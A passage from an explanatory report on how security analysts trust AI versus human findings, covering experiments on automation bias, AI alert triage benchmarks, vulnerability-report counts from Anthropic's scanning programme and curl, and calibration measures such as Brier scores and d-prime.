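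Experiments on code review have found smaller effects or none. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two. Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted code changes slightly less often when the label said a machine had written them. Singh and colleagues, in a separate experiment from the eSentire study, asked 385 developers to accept or reject revisions labelled as human or AI work, and found no statistically supported effect of the label. The developers did accept more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

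Yet when Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people who review code, 64.9% gave AI-authored changes a lower initial trust rating than human-authored changes, and 61.1% said they require more evidence for the AI-authored ones. Some of this doubt may be justified, since the reviewers were thinking of real changes from real tools. They may also be less strict with AI than they say they are.

### Reasons to doubt a machine's finding

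One explanation is accountability. An analyst who closes an alert may have to defend that decision months later, and an AI system can't share the blame as a colleague can. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of reviewers said unclear ownership would make them pause their review of an AI-authored change, compared with 14.6% for a human-authored one. If part of a change remained uncertain, 43.9% would block it if AI had written it, compared with 19.4% if a person had. Van Gerwen and colleagues describe an experiment by Whyte on a cyber-conflict scenario, in which experts given the same information showed algorithm aversion unless they believed that people were in the loop. This fits the preference for human-verified findings in WhiteHat's 2020 survey.

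However, accountability could also push an analyst towards accepting AI findings, because following the tool that management bought is easier to defend than overruling it and being wrong. Van Gerwen and colleagues cite one review in which a greater sense of accountability reduced automation bias, and a study that challenges this.

Analysts can also question a colleague. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) describes trust in code review as traditionally based on interpersonal knowledge, shared context and identifiable contributors. Someone who knows that a colleague reads logs carefully but muddles time zones can ask about the times and accept the rest. Newer AI systems can answer questions too, but the analysts in the study by Banstola and colleagues seldom asked their AI companion any. They may not have expected useful answers, or may have found it quicker to look for themselves. Human sources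 can't always be questioned either. Van Gerwen's students could not question A. Milliband, who appeared only as a name on a page.

A third explanation, from psychology, is that people may expect machines to be nearly perfect and people to be fallible, so one visible mistake reduces trust in a machine more than it would reduce trust in a person. Dzindolet and colleagues called this expectation the "perfect automation schema", and Madhavan and Wiegmann made a similar argument in a 2007 review comparing trust in people with trust in automation. The best-known evidence is a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperformed human forecasters. An analyst who once found a made-up log entry in an AI system's report might discount the system's later reports, but forgive a colleague who misread a log entry.

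The strongest evidence that a few mistakes don't always destroy trust in an AI comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed figures they believed an AI had extracted from company reports. The first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half. There was no meaningful difference in how the two groups treated the next seven. However, some participants may not have noticed the early errors, and a task of ten items is too short for people to develop much of a relationship with the AI.

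Finally, AI systems often lack local knowledge. An analyst knows that the accounts department moved offices last week, or that a noisy server belongs to a research group, and the AI system may have no record of either. Reviewers in the survey by Rahman and colleagues also mentioned how hard it is to validate plausible code without reliable project context. Doubting AI findings for this reason would be justified, because a source that lacks relevant facts will be wrong more often. But missing local knowledge can't easily explain why readers would judge the same finding differently when it is labelled as AI-generated rather than human-written, unless they assume that the human author knew something the report left out.

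Missing local knowledge also doesn't explain the clearest error that Banstola and colleagues found, because a careful reading of the ticket would have prevented it. An alert had fired because a Windows computer contacted a public service that tells computers their own internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses the same service, and the alert linked to a page about one such program as background. The AI companion wrote its report as though that program were on the computer, even though it had found no matching activity there. Analysts flatly contradicted the companion on six other tickets, but Banstola and colleagues consider those judgement calls.

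### Why analysts accept AI findings anyway

Accepting a finding usually takes less work than rejecting it. An analyst who accepts the laptop report clicks a button, while one who rejects it has to work out what did happen and write that up. Beck and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to measure the effect of this extra work. Each participant, recruited online in the United States, saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions. Beside each table was a figure "according to the AI", which the participant marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and made four of the last seven wrong. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

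Participants who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections and let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result in its discussion of automation bias. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though accuracy didn't differ in a regression that controlled for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people accept more figures, both right and wrong. For clearing verdicts, the harm from this would outweigh the benefit, because wrongly accepting one can leave an attacker inside.

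Attitudes towards AI mattered more than the other factors Beck and colleagues tested. Some participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. The experiment had no condition in which the figures came from a person, so it can't show whether people defer more to AI than to a colleague.

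Fluent prose probably also makes people more likely to trust a finding, though none of these experiments varied fluency directly. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Language models rarely make spelling mistakes, so their errors are more likely to be the kind people miss. An analyst who has learned to distrust sloppy tickets from colleagues gets no such warning from a tidy report that contains a wrong inference.

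A high volume of findings makes this worse because analysts have less time to judge each one. Beck and colleagues cite research by Rastogi and colleagues in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had little time to decide.

Studies of online participants may exaggerate automation bias, since these participants have little reason to care about emissions tables. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies of the bias by who took part. Three studies in which experts did a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of it, and the four studies that found no evidence also used experts on suitable tasks.

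But experts are susceptible too. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested 167 professional security analysts on real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the AI agent in the trial. One group saw the agent's verdicts with brief explanations, and a control group worked without them. To see how analysts handled mistakes, Bono altered some verdicts and gave them plausible explanations, so that in each queue of 25 emails the agent appeared to have cleared one malicious email and flagged one harmless one.

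Analysts were much more willing to follow the agent when it cleared an email than when it flagged one. Those who saw its verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for the control group, which worked unaided. On the emails it had wrongly flagged, 54% of their answers were wrong, compared with 48% for the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

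Some of this deference was sensible. Bono had told the analysts that about 95% of the agent's clearing verdicts were correct, compared with 80% of its "malicious" verdicts. On harmless emails that the agent had cleared, they agreed with it 86% of the time, while the control group got only 65% of those emails right. Across the 20 cleared emails in a queue, that is about 17 correct answers with the agent and 13 without. The analysts with the agent made fewer mistakes overall, but they more often made the dangerous mistake of judging a malicious email harmless. The cleared emails came last in their queue, whereas the control group saw all its emails in random order, so fatigue may explain part of the difference.

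### Distrusting AI and accepting most of its output

People's general opinion of AI poorly predicts what they do with a particular finding. Cadets in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than people, while the public tended to agree, yet the cadets followed the AI's advice about as often as the human's. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), an experiment with 34 participants, fuller explanations raised software engineers' trust in an AI reviewer, but their trust didn't correlate with how often they followed its recommendation. An experiment that small could have missed a modest link, and Beck and colleagues did find one between attitudes and corrections. Trust and reliance therefore seem to be related, but only weakly.

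Suppose an analyst believes that AI findings are wrong one time in ten and colleagues' findings one time in twenty. During a shift, the analyst receives 60 findings from an AI system, of which 50 clear familiar alerts and 10 are alarms. A proper check takes 15 minutes, so checking all 60 would take 15 hours. The analyst spends three hours checking the 10 alarms and two clearances that look odd, and rejects five of the alarms. The analyst accepts the other 48 findings without checking them. The analyst also receives three findings from colleagues and asks about each one before accepting it.

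In a survey, this analyst would truthfully say that they trust colleagues more than AI. The logs would show that they checked only 12 of the AI's 60 findings and accepted 55, while checking all three findings from colleagues. If the AI's errors were spread evenly, about five of the 48 unchecked findings would be wrong by the analyst's own estimate of its error rate.

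## Establishing how reliable AI and human findings are

The analyst in that example assumed an error rate of one in ten for the AI system and one in twenty for colleagues. Few teams could say where such numbers come from. In Bromiley's survey, only a quarter tracked the recall of their AI tools, and probably even fewer teams score their own analysts' verdicts. To compare the two sources fairly, a team has to evaluate both with the same procedure.

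### A fair test of two sources

The team starts with a task narrow enough to have right answers, such as deciding whether a malicious-domain alert comes from a real intrusion. It then draws a random sample of these alerts and gives the same alerts and logs to both the AI and the analysts. Sampling at random from verdicts they have already produced takes less work, but if the AI gets the routine work, this compares its verdicts on easy alerts with the analysts' verdicts on hard ones.

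The team should also choose a reference standard before anyone sees a score. For a software flaw, the usual standard is reproduction, in which a tester follows the report and checks whether the program fails as described. A working proof of concept, a small program that triggers the flaw, shows that the flaw exists but not that an attacker could gain anything from it. Failing to reproduce a flaw is weaker evidence, because the tester may have the wrong version or settings.

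When an alert concerns an event that can't be reproduced, such as a past login, a panel of experts can review all the logs without knowing which source reached which verdict. Panels are slow, and because experts disagree, at least two of them should judge each case separately and the team should record how often they agree.

Reliability can also be judged by later events, such as whether someone finds an intruder or a maintainer releases a fix. This takes little effort, but it overstates the reliability of verdicts that there is no problem, such as the 38 that analysts accepted in the study by Banstola and colleagues, because nobody may ever discover a wrong one.

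The analysts' own everyday verdicts are the one standard to avoid when measuring reliability. Under that standard, analysts are right 100% of the time by definition, and the AI system is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with an analyst.

Scorers shouldn't know who produced each finding, because van Gerwen's students rejected more advice when it carried an AI's name. Deleting the name may not be enough. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that AI involvement in a vulnerability report is generally easy to tell from its language, length and detail. Someone who isn't scoring should therefore rewrite every finding in the same short form, with the claim, the evidence and the affected system.

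The team can measure precision by reviewing only the alarms. To measure recall, it must also review the verdicts that cleared activity, because any missed attacks are among them.

Recall is harder to measure for software flaws, because nobody knows how many flaws a program contains. One solution is to plant known flaws in a copy of the code and count how many each source finds. Another is to estimate the total from the overlap between two searches. Suppose an AI system finds 40 real flaws and human testers find 30, with 10 in common. The testers found a quarter of the flaws that the AI system found. If they also found a quarter of all the flaws, the program contains about 120. That estimate is probably too low, because both searches tend to find the easy flaws, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance.

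### How many findings to check

Checking a finding can cost far more than producing it. In the October slides, Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them all would take engineers 1,780 hours and cost $128,000. Checking a random sample of 60 would take 30 hours.

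Suppose the engineers check those 60 findings and find no errors. If the source's true error rate is *p*, the chance of 60 correct findings in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. This is about 4.6% for an error rate of 5%, and lower for higher error rates, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper limit at about 3/*n* when *n* randomly chosen findings contain no errors. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. An upper limit of 1% requires 300 findings without an error, and 0.1% requires 3,000.

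Finding no errors in a sample of 60 is encouraging, but it can't distinguish a source that is wrong once in a thousand findings from one that is wrong once in 25. If three of the 60 are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%.

Estimating how often an AI system misses attacks takes a much larger sample, because attacks are rare among alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large site where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. An AI system that cleared every alert at that site would miss every attack, but a team that checked 60 of its verdicts at random would have a more than 99% chance of finding no errors.

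To show that a system misses fewer than 5% of attacks, the team needs to test it on about 60 attacks and find no misses. If one alert in 10,000 is an attack, the team would have to draw about 600,000 alerts at random. That is too many to review by hand, so the team has to enrich the sample with attacks. It can replay recorded intrusions, have colleagues stage attacks on the network, or check cleared alerts that look suspicious more often than ordinary ones.

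Results from an enriched sample must be weighted to correct for how it was drawn. If the team checks one in ten of the suspicious clearances and one in 1,000 of the rest, each miss it finds among the suspicious ones stands for about ten, and each miss among the rest stands for about 1,000. Recall measured on staged attacks needs no such weighting, but it holds only for attacks like the staged ones. Precision measured on an enriched sample doesn't apply to ordinary work, because the sample contains a far higher share of attacks than the team normally sees.

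### When a team checks one source more than the other

Most teams never run a test like this and go by the errors they happen to have found. That number depends on how hard they looked. Suppose an AI system and a group of analysts each produce 100 findings, and 10 of each are wrong. The team picks 80 of the AI system's findings and 30 of the analysts' findings at random, and checks them so well that no error slips through. On average, it gets these results:

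| | AI system | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong findings | 10 | 10 |
| Findings checked | 80 | 30 |
| Errors discovered | 8 | 3 |
| Errors still undiscovered | 2 | 7 |
| Errors discovered per finding produced | 8% | 3% |
| Errors discovered per finding checked | 10% | 10% |

The analysts look nearly three times as reliable as the AI system, although both are wrong equally often and the team is still relying on seven of the analysts' errors. If the team then decides that the analysts need less checking, it will find even fewer of their mistakes, and they will look even more reliable. Similarly, if the team were too busy to check most of the AI system's output, it would miss more of the system's mistakes and overestimate its reliability.

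Dividing by the number of findings checked gives the right error rate here only because the team chose the findings at random. If it had picked the 30 analyst findings that looked oddest, and these included nine of the ten errors, the analysts' error rate would have come out at 30% instead of the true 10%. If it had picked the 30 that were quickest to confirm, and only one was wrong, the rate would have come out at about 3%. People usually choose what to check by how suspicious or important it looks, so a team that wants an error rate has to add some random checks and calculate the rate from those alone. It also needs enough of them, since three errors in 30 random checks are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 27%.

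### AI systems sorting alerts

ALERT-BENCH, a test of alert triage, has the advantage of including decisions to dismiss an alert. To build it, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through software that collects logs and raises alerts. An AI system receives one alert, decides which logs to search, and then escalates the alert to an analyst or dismisses it. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 belonged to the attack. The reference standard was a set of annotations marking which recorded events were part of the attack, so it didn't depend on an analyst's opinion of each alert.

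The researchers tried five common ways of organising the work of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The simplest, in which the model makes up to three searches and then answers, performed best. About 99% of the alerts it escalated were real attacks, so a team that reviewed only those would have thought it nearly perfect. About 92% of the alerts it dismissed were harmless, but it also dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts.

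Many of the misses followed searches that returned nothing. One method, which uses each result to guide the next search, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found some. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Asking the model to review its own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and in another it corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

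Tsegai and colleagues then built a system, AIDA, in which one AI agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the ideal share, since 18% of the alerts belonged to an attack.

That result is less impressive because the attack alerts were so alike that a simple filter would have done better than AIDA. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. Only five attack alerts came from outside the attack's two main stages, which both probed a website for weaknesses, and AIDA missed four of them. It did better in a second scenario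 with more varied attacks, missing one of 20 attack alerts.

AIDA's precision would also fall sharply in a real SOC. It escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts and had a precision of 95%. If it performed equally well on a million alerts of which 0.01% belonged to attacks, it would catch 97 of the 100 attack alerts but also escalate nearly 12,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it escalated would belong to attacks.

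The 40% miss rate shouldn't be taken as a measure of today's products, because GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and far stronger models have come out since. Results also depend heavily on the choice of model. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on five openly available models, recall ranged from 9% to 100%, and the model that caught every attack alert had a precision of only 64%. No human analysts worked through the same alerts, so the 40% can't be compared with a human miss rate.

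### Large AI searches for vulnerabilities

The AI company Anthropic uses its Claude models, including one called Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. Some of this work belongs to Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and also gives partner organisations access to the models. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source work, and people often confuse them. As of 2 November they were:

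| Stage | Findings | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any review |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates examined by outside security firms |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firms judged real |
| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 sent to maintainers after review, 3,225 sent without it |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers responded to |
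| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix |

Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2% is the share of reviewed findings that were confirmed. It doesn't directly measure the other 83% of candidates, which weren't reviewed. The firms' sample wasn't random, since the programme prioritises critical and high-severity findings, so the rate for the rest could be higher or lower.

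In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, questioned the 94.2% rate. It counted 419 withdrawn findings and more than 1,650 duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger and doubted that the rate accounted for them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) states that the rate counts duplicates as real, along with bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. This is defensible for measuring reliability, because a second report of a real flaw is still correct. The withdrawals are harder to interpret because they include retractions, entries that repeated a known issue, and entries whose details Anthropic edited.

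The same review reports 217 fixed flaws, far fewer than Anthropic's 629. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a small German news site, the 217 are the ledger entries marked "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The ledger's count has changed little since September, when *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put it at 202.

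Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) counts 5,276 findings as validated, with 217 of them fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. But that total is only the ledger's 7,349 entries minus duplicates and withdrawals, and it includes thousands of reports that Anthropic sent out without an outside review.

None of the fix counts measures how often the AI is right, because a correct report can wait months for a volunteer to deal with it. Anthropic describes patches as a lagging indicator. A fix is still useful evidence that a report was correct, since maintainers seldom patch a problem that doesn't exist. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos. That is strong evidence that the model finds many real flaws,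 but calculating its precision would also require the number of candidates Mozilla rejected.

The largest total comes from Anthropic's partners. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. This figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, who may have defined "verified" differently, so it shouldn't be added to the open-source counts.

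### What curl's maintainers found

The curl project has published its verdicts on a complete batch of AI findings, which is rare. On 5 November it received 45 reported vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. In their initial verdicts, described in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers classified five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 as ordinary bugs, and three as not bugs. They judged the last report completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have introduced the reported vulnerability.

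Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, but only five (11%) described a vulnerability. These rates differ only because they use different reference standards. The choice of standard also explains much of the apparent conflict between curl's 11% and Anthropic's 94.2%, since the outside firms accept real bugs that a project may not regard as security problems.

Curl has also been raising its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, so reports it would once have confirmed now count as ordinary bugs. Individual verdicts also seem to have changed within days. VulnCheck's review, published on 9 November, counted six confirmed vulnerabilities among the first 34 reports, but by 18 November only five of all 45 reports were confirmed. KIberblick mentions a similar case from May, in which Anthropic's model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but after hours of checking the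 maintainers accepted only one, of low severity.

The curl project's experience shows how quickly a reliability figure goes out of date. In January, curl received seven reports within 16 hours, none of which identified a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). By April, the project was confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities and another 30% as lesser bugs, according to *Nödrop*, an article in the Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen. A maintainer who still judged AI reports by January's would now be rejecting many real bugs.

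Accurate reports haven't reduced the maintainers' workload, because each report takes hours or days to assess and good ones take longer than bad ones. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) describes the main maintainers as overloaded. Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can help assess them. Of the 41 real problems in the November batch, 11 were still unfixed on 18 November.

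Curl no longer receives any purely human reports, so its current reports can't be used to compare AI reports with human ones. All of the hundreds of reports that arrived in the months before October involved AI to some extent.

### How often people are wrong

Human findings rarely come with an error rate, which makes it easy to compare AI with an imaginary analyst who is always right. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2023) measured how consistently 196 people rated software flaws using CVSS, the standard severity scale. When 59 of them later rated the same flaws again, 68% of those 59 gave different severity ratings. So when an AI system's rating differs from an expert's, the difference may be no larger than the one between that expert's own ratings on two different days.

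Some of the disagreement over AI findings leans in one direction, with the AI rating them as more severe than maintainers do. KIberblick, citing VulnCheck, reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. Selection may explain part of the gap. If Anthropic reports the findings that Claude rates most severe, they will include many that Claude happened to overrate. But curl's maintainers also complain of overstated severity, and Stenberg adds that human reporters, too, are bad at judging severity and at telling bugs from vulnerabilities.

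The best-known figure in SOCs comes from the title of *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022). The paper is a qualitative study of how analysts see the alarms they receive, so the 99% isn't a measured average. It also refers to alarms from detection tools and doesn't measure how often analysts' own verdicts are wrong. Analysts are right to close many of these alarms because they are what Tsegai and colleagues call benign triggers, where a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate.

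Alarms like these can still cause human errors. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who cope with the volume by skimming, suppressing whole categories of alert, or trusting the tool's severity score, any of which can let an attack through. Researchers have rarely measured how often that happens, though in Bono's phishing trial the unaided control group misjudged about a third of one set of harmless emails.

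Manual code review also misses flaws. Хакер's *Исследователи пытаются понять, сколько уязвимостей обнаружила Claude Mythos* (2026), a Russian-language article, lists flaws that Anthropic says its model found in three widely used open-source projects: a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a product page, mentions more than 500 previously unknown flaws, some of which had survived decades of expert review. Anthropic is selling the tool, but there is similar evidence from curl, whose code Stenberg describes as among the most widely scrutinised and audited in the world. AI tools are still finding old bugs in it.

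These discoveries don't give a miss rate for human reviewers, because nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers caught over the same decades, or whether anyone had ever read the flawed lines closely. The comparison also counts only flaws that people missed and AI found. Flaws that AI missed and people found would show up only if somebody gave both the same code.

### Human, AI and joint summaries compared

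An earlier study, *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), did give people and an AI the same cases. The researchers took 50 closed security incidents at Google, each with a summary written by a human analyst at the time, and had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, write a second summary from the same records. Fifteen Google analysts read the records of randomly chosen incidents and picked the better summary, making 211 comparisons in all.

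The analysts preferred the human summary in 61% of comparisons. They pointed out factual errors in the AI summary in 42% of comparisons and in the human one in 4%. The AI's errors included presenting a codename for the incident as the name of the malware and reporting repair work that nobody had done. However, in 41% of comparisons, analysts credited the AI summary with relevant details, many of which the human one lacked.

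The comparison was at least partly blind. The analysts saw the summaries as A and B in random order, and the instructions didn't identify the writers. The analysts could probably often guess which summary was the AI's, since AI summaries tended to be longer and included stock phrases that an analyst wouldn't bother to write. But at least one analyst guessed wrong and complained of "hallucinations" in a summary that a person had written.

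The gap between 42% and 4% may exaggerate the real difference in errors. Kramer and colleagues counted faults that analysts mentioned while explaining their choice, and those who preferred the human summary had more reason to list the AI's mistakes. However, the 42% is in line with a separate experiment in which analysts edited 75 AI drafts and said 59% needed at least one factual correction. Both results come from a model that is well out of date, and both concern summarizing finished investigations, which is easier than deciding whether an alert is real.

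Finally, Kramer and colleagues compared the joint summaries, which participants had edited from AI drafts, with the original human summaries. Two analysts who hadn't taken part before made 150 comparisons. They preferred the joint summary in 77% and the human one in 11%, and rated the two about equal in the rest. Kramer and colleagues don't report whether the analysts knew which summary was which. The conditions also differed, because the people who wrote the original summaries were dealing with real incidents, possibly in a hurry, while those who edited the AI drafts were taking part in a study. The same participants also wrote 67 summaries from scratch during the study, and comparing the joint summaries with those would have shown how much of the improvement came from the AI.

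## Measuring whether trust matches reliability

Suppose a team has tested its AI system and found that 95% of its clearing verdicts and 80% of its alarms are correct. To find out whether analysts trust the system about that much, the team can ask them how much they trust it, ask them how likely each finding is to be correct, or watch what they do with findings the team already knows are right or wrong. These methods often give different answers, and a team that asks only the first question will learn little about calibration.

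### Trust questionnaires

A trust questionnaire asks people how strongly they agree with statements such as "I can count on this system" and averages the answers into a score. The score alone can't show whether that trust matches the system's reliability. An average of 6 out of 7 would be too high for a system that is wrong half the time, but reasonable for one that is wrong once in a thousand findings. Even when the error rate is known, nobody can say exactly which rate deserves a 6. The score also combines trust in different kinds of findings, so an analyst who believes every verdict that activity is harmless and doubts every alarm may get the same score as a colleague who does the reverse.

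Scores also predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the AI, so a low score may sometimes reflect careful checking rather than distrust of the tool.

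Self-reports can even contradict behaviour. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but in practice were more likely to disregard the automated aids.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accept correct AI advice and reject incorrect advice. Twenty of them also collected ratings, such as trust or confidence, but the review concludes that these don't necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of the studies used laypeople or crowd workers, so the results may not carry over to security professionals. Ratings can still help explain behaviour, for example when analysts ignore a tool that is usually right.

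### Stated probabilities

Analysts can instead state the probability that each finding is right, and the team later compares these probabilities with the reference standard. This puts trust and reliability on the same scale.

To draw a calibration curve, the team groups findings by the probability an analyst gave them, then plots the share of each group that proved right against that probability. If 90% of the findings the analyst rated at 90% were right, the point lies on the diagonal. If only 70% were right, it lies below the diagonal, and the analyst trusts those findings too much. Each point needs many findings to be precise. When 16 out of 20 prove right, the true share could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

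An analyst can have a perfect calibration curve and still be poor at telling good findings from bad ones. In the earlier example, the system is right on 90% of domain alerts and 60% of login alerts, and the two types are equally common. An analyst who reports 75% confidence in every finding has a curve with a single point, exactly on the diagonal.

The Brier score takes this weakness into account. For each finding, the team subtracts the outcome *o* (1 if the finding was right, 0 if it was wrong) from the stated probability *p*, squares the result, and averages over all findings:

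Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily, since a probability of 90% scores 0.01 if the finding is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The analyst who always says 75% would score about 0.188. A colleague who says 90% for domain alerts and 60% for login alerts would score 0.165, while one who says 95% for everything would score 0.228. Analysts get the best expected score by stating what they believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate.

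Brier scores from different sets of findings aren't comparable. If 95% of clearing verdicts are right, an analyst who states 95% confidence in every one scores about 0.048 without reading any. The team should compare each analyst's score with the score they would have got on the same findings by always stating the percentage of verdicts that were right.

People can estimate a probability well and still make a poor decision. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) re-examines an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants were better at estimating probabilities than at making yes-or-no predictions, and their predictions didn't consistently follow from their estimates. An analyst could similarly judge that an alert has a 30% chance of being an attack and close it anyway.

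### Acceptance of right and wrong findings

To measure reliance, a team counts how often analysts accept correct findings and how often they accept incorrect ones. It needs both rates because an analyst can get a perfect score on correct findings by accepting everything, or on incorrect findings by rejecting everything.

Subtracting the acceptance rate for wrong findings from the rate for right ones gives a rough idea of how well analysts tell them apart. But the difference also depends on how willing analysts are to accept findings in general, and it has to shrink as both rates approach 100%. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell right findings from wrong ones. In its simplest model, each finding seems more or less convincing to the analyst, who accepts any finding above some threshold. Right findings are more convincing on average, but the bell curves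 for right and wrong findings overlap.

D-prime is the distance between the centres of those two curves, measured in standard deviations. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, calculate it for AI advice as follows:

d-prime = z(acceptance when right) − z(acceptance when wrong)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d-prime of 0 means the analyst accepts right and wrong findings equally often. The response bias is half the sum of the same two z-scores, with the sign reversed. It is negative for an analyst who tends to accept findings and positive for one who tends to reject them.

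For example, an analyst who accepts 69% of correct findings and 31% of wrong ones has a d-prime of about 1. After a manager urges everyone to trust the tool more, the analyst accepts 93% of correct findings and 69% of wrong ones. The gap between the two rates has shrunk from 38 percentage points to 24, but d-prime is still about 1. The analyst has lowered the threshold for accepting findings without getting better or worse at telling correct findings from wrong ones.

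A team that looks only at an overall score could mistake a greater willingness to follow advice for better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of trials with appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations led people to follow more advice, but the effect didn't measurably differ between right and wrong advice, so there was no clear sign that people had become better at choosing which advice to follow.

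Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a d-prime of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling when the AI was right, and a response bias of about 0.63, which means they were reluctant to change their minds.

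Whether reluctance to accept the AI's advice is a mistake depends on how accurate the person is without it. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%. People would have done better by accepting more of the AI's advice, even if some of it was wrong.

Guo and colleagues argue that accepting an AI's mistake is not always over-reliance. In their framework, people over-rely only if they follow the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would with the same information. The framework divides their losses into those caused by following the AI too often or too rarely overall and those caused by following it in the wrong cases. In an experiment using questions from a law-school admission test, participants followed the AI too often, but this caused little of their loss. Far more came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general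 warning to be sceptical would hardly have helped.

### Recording the analyst's own judgement first

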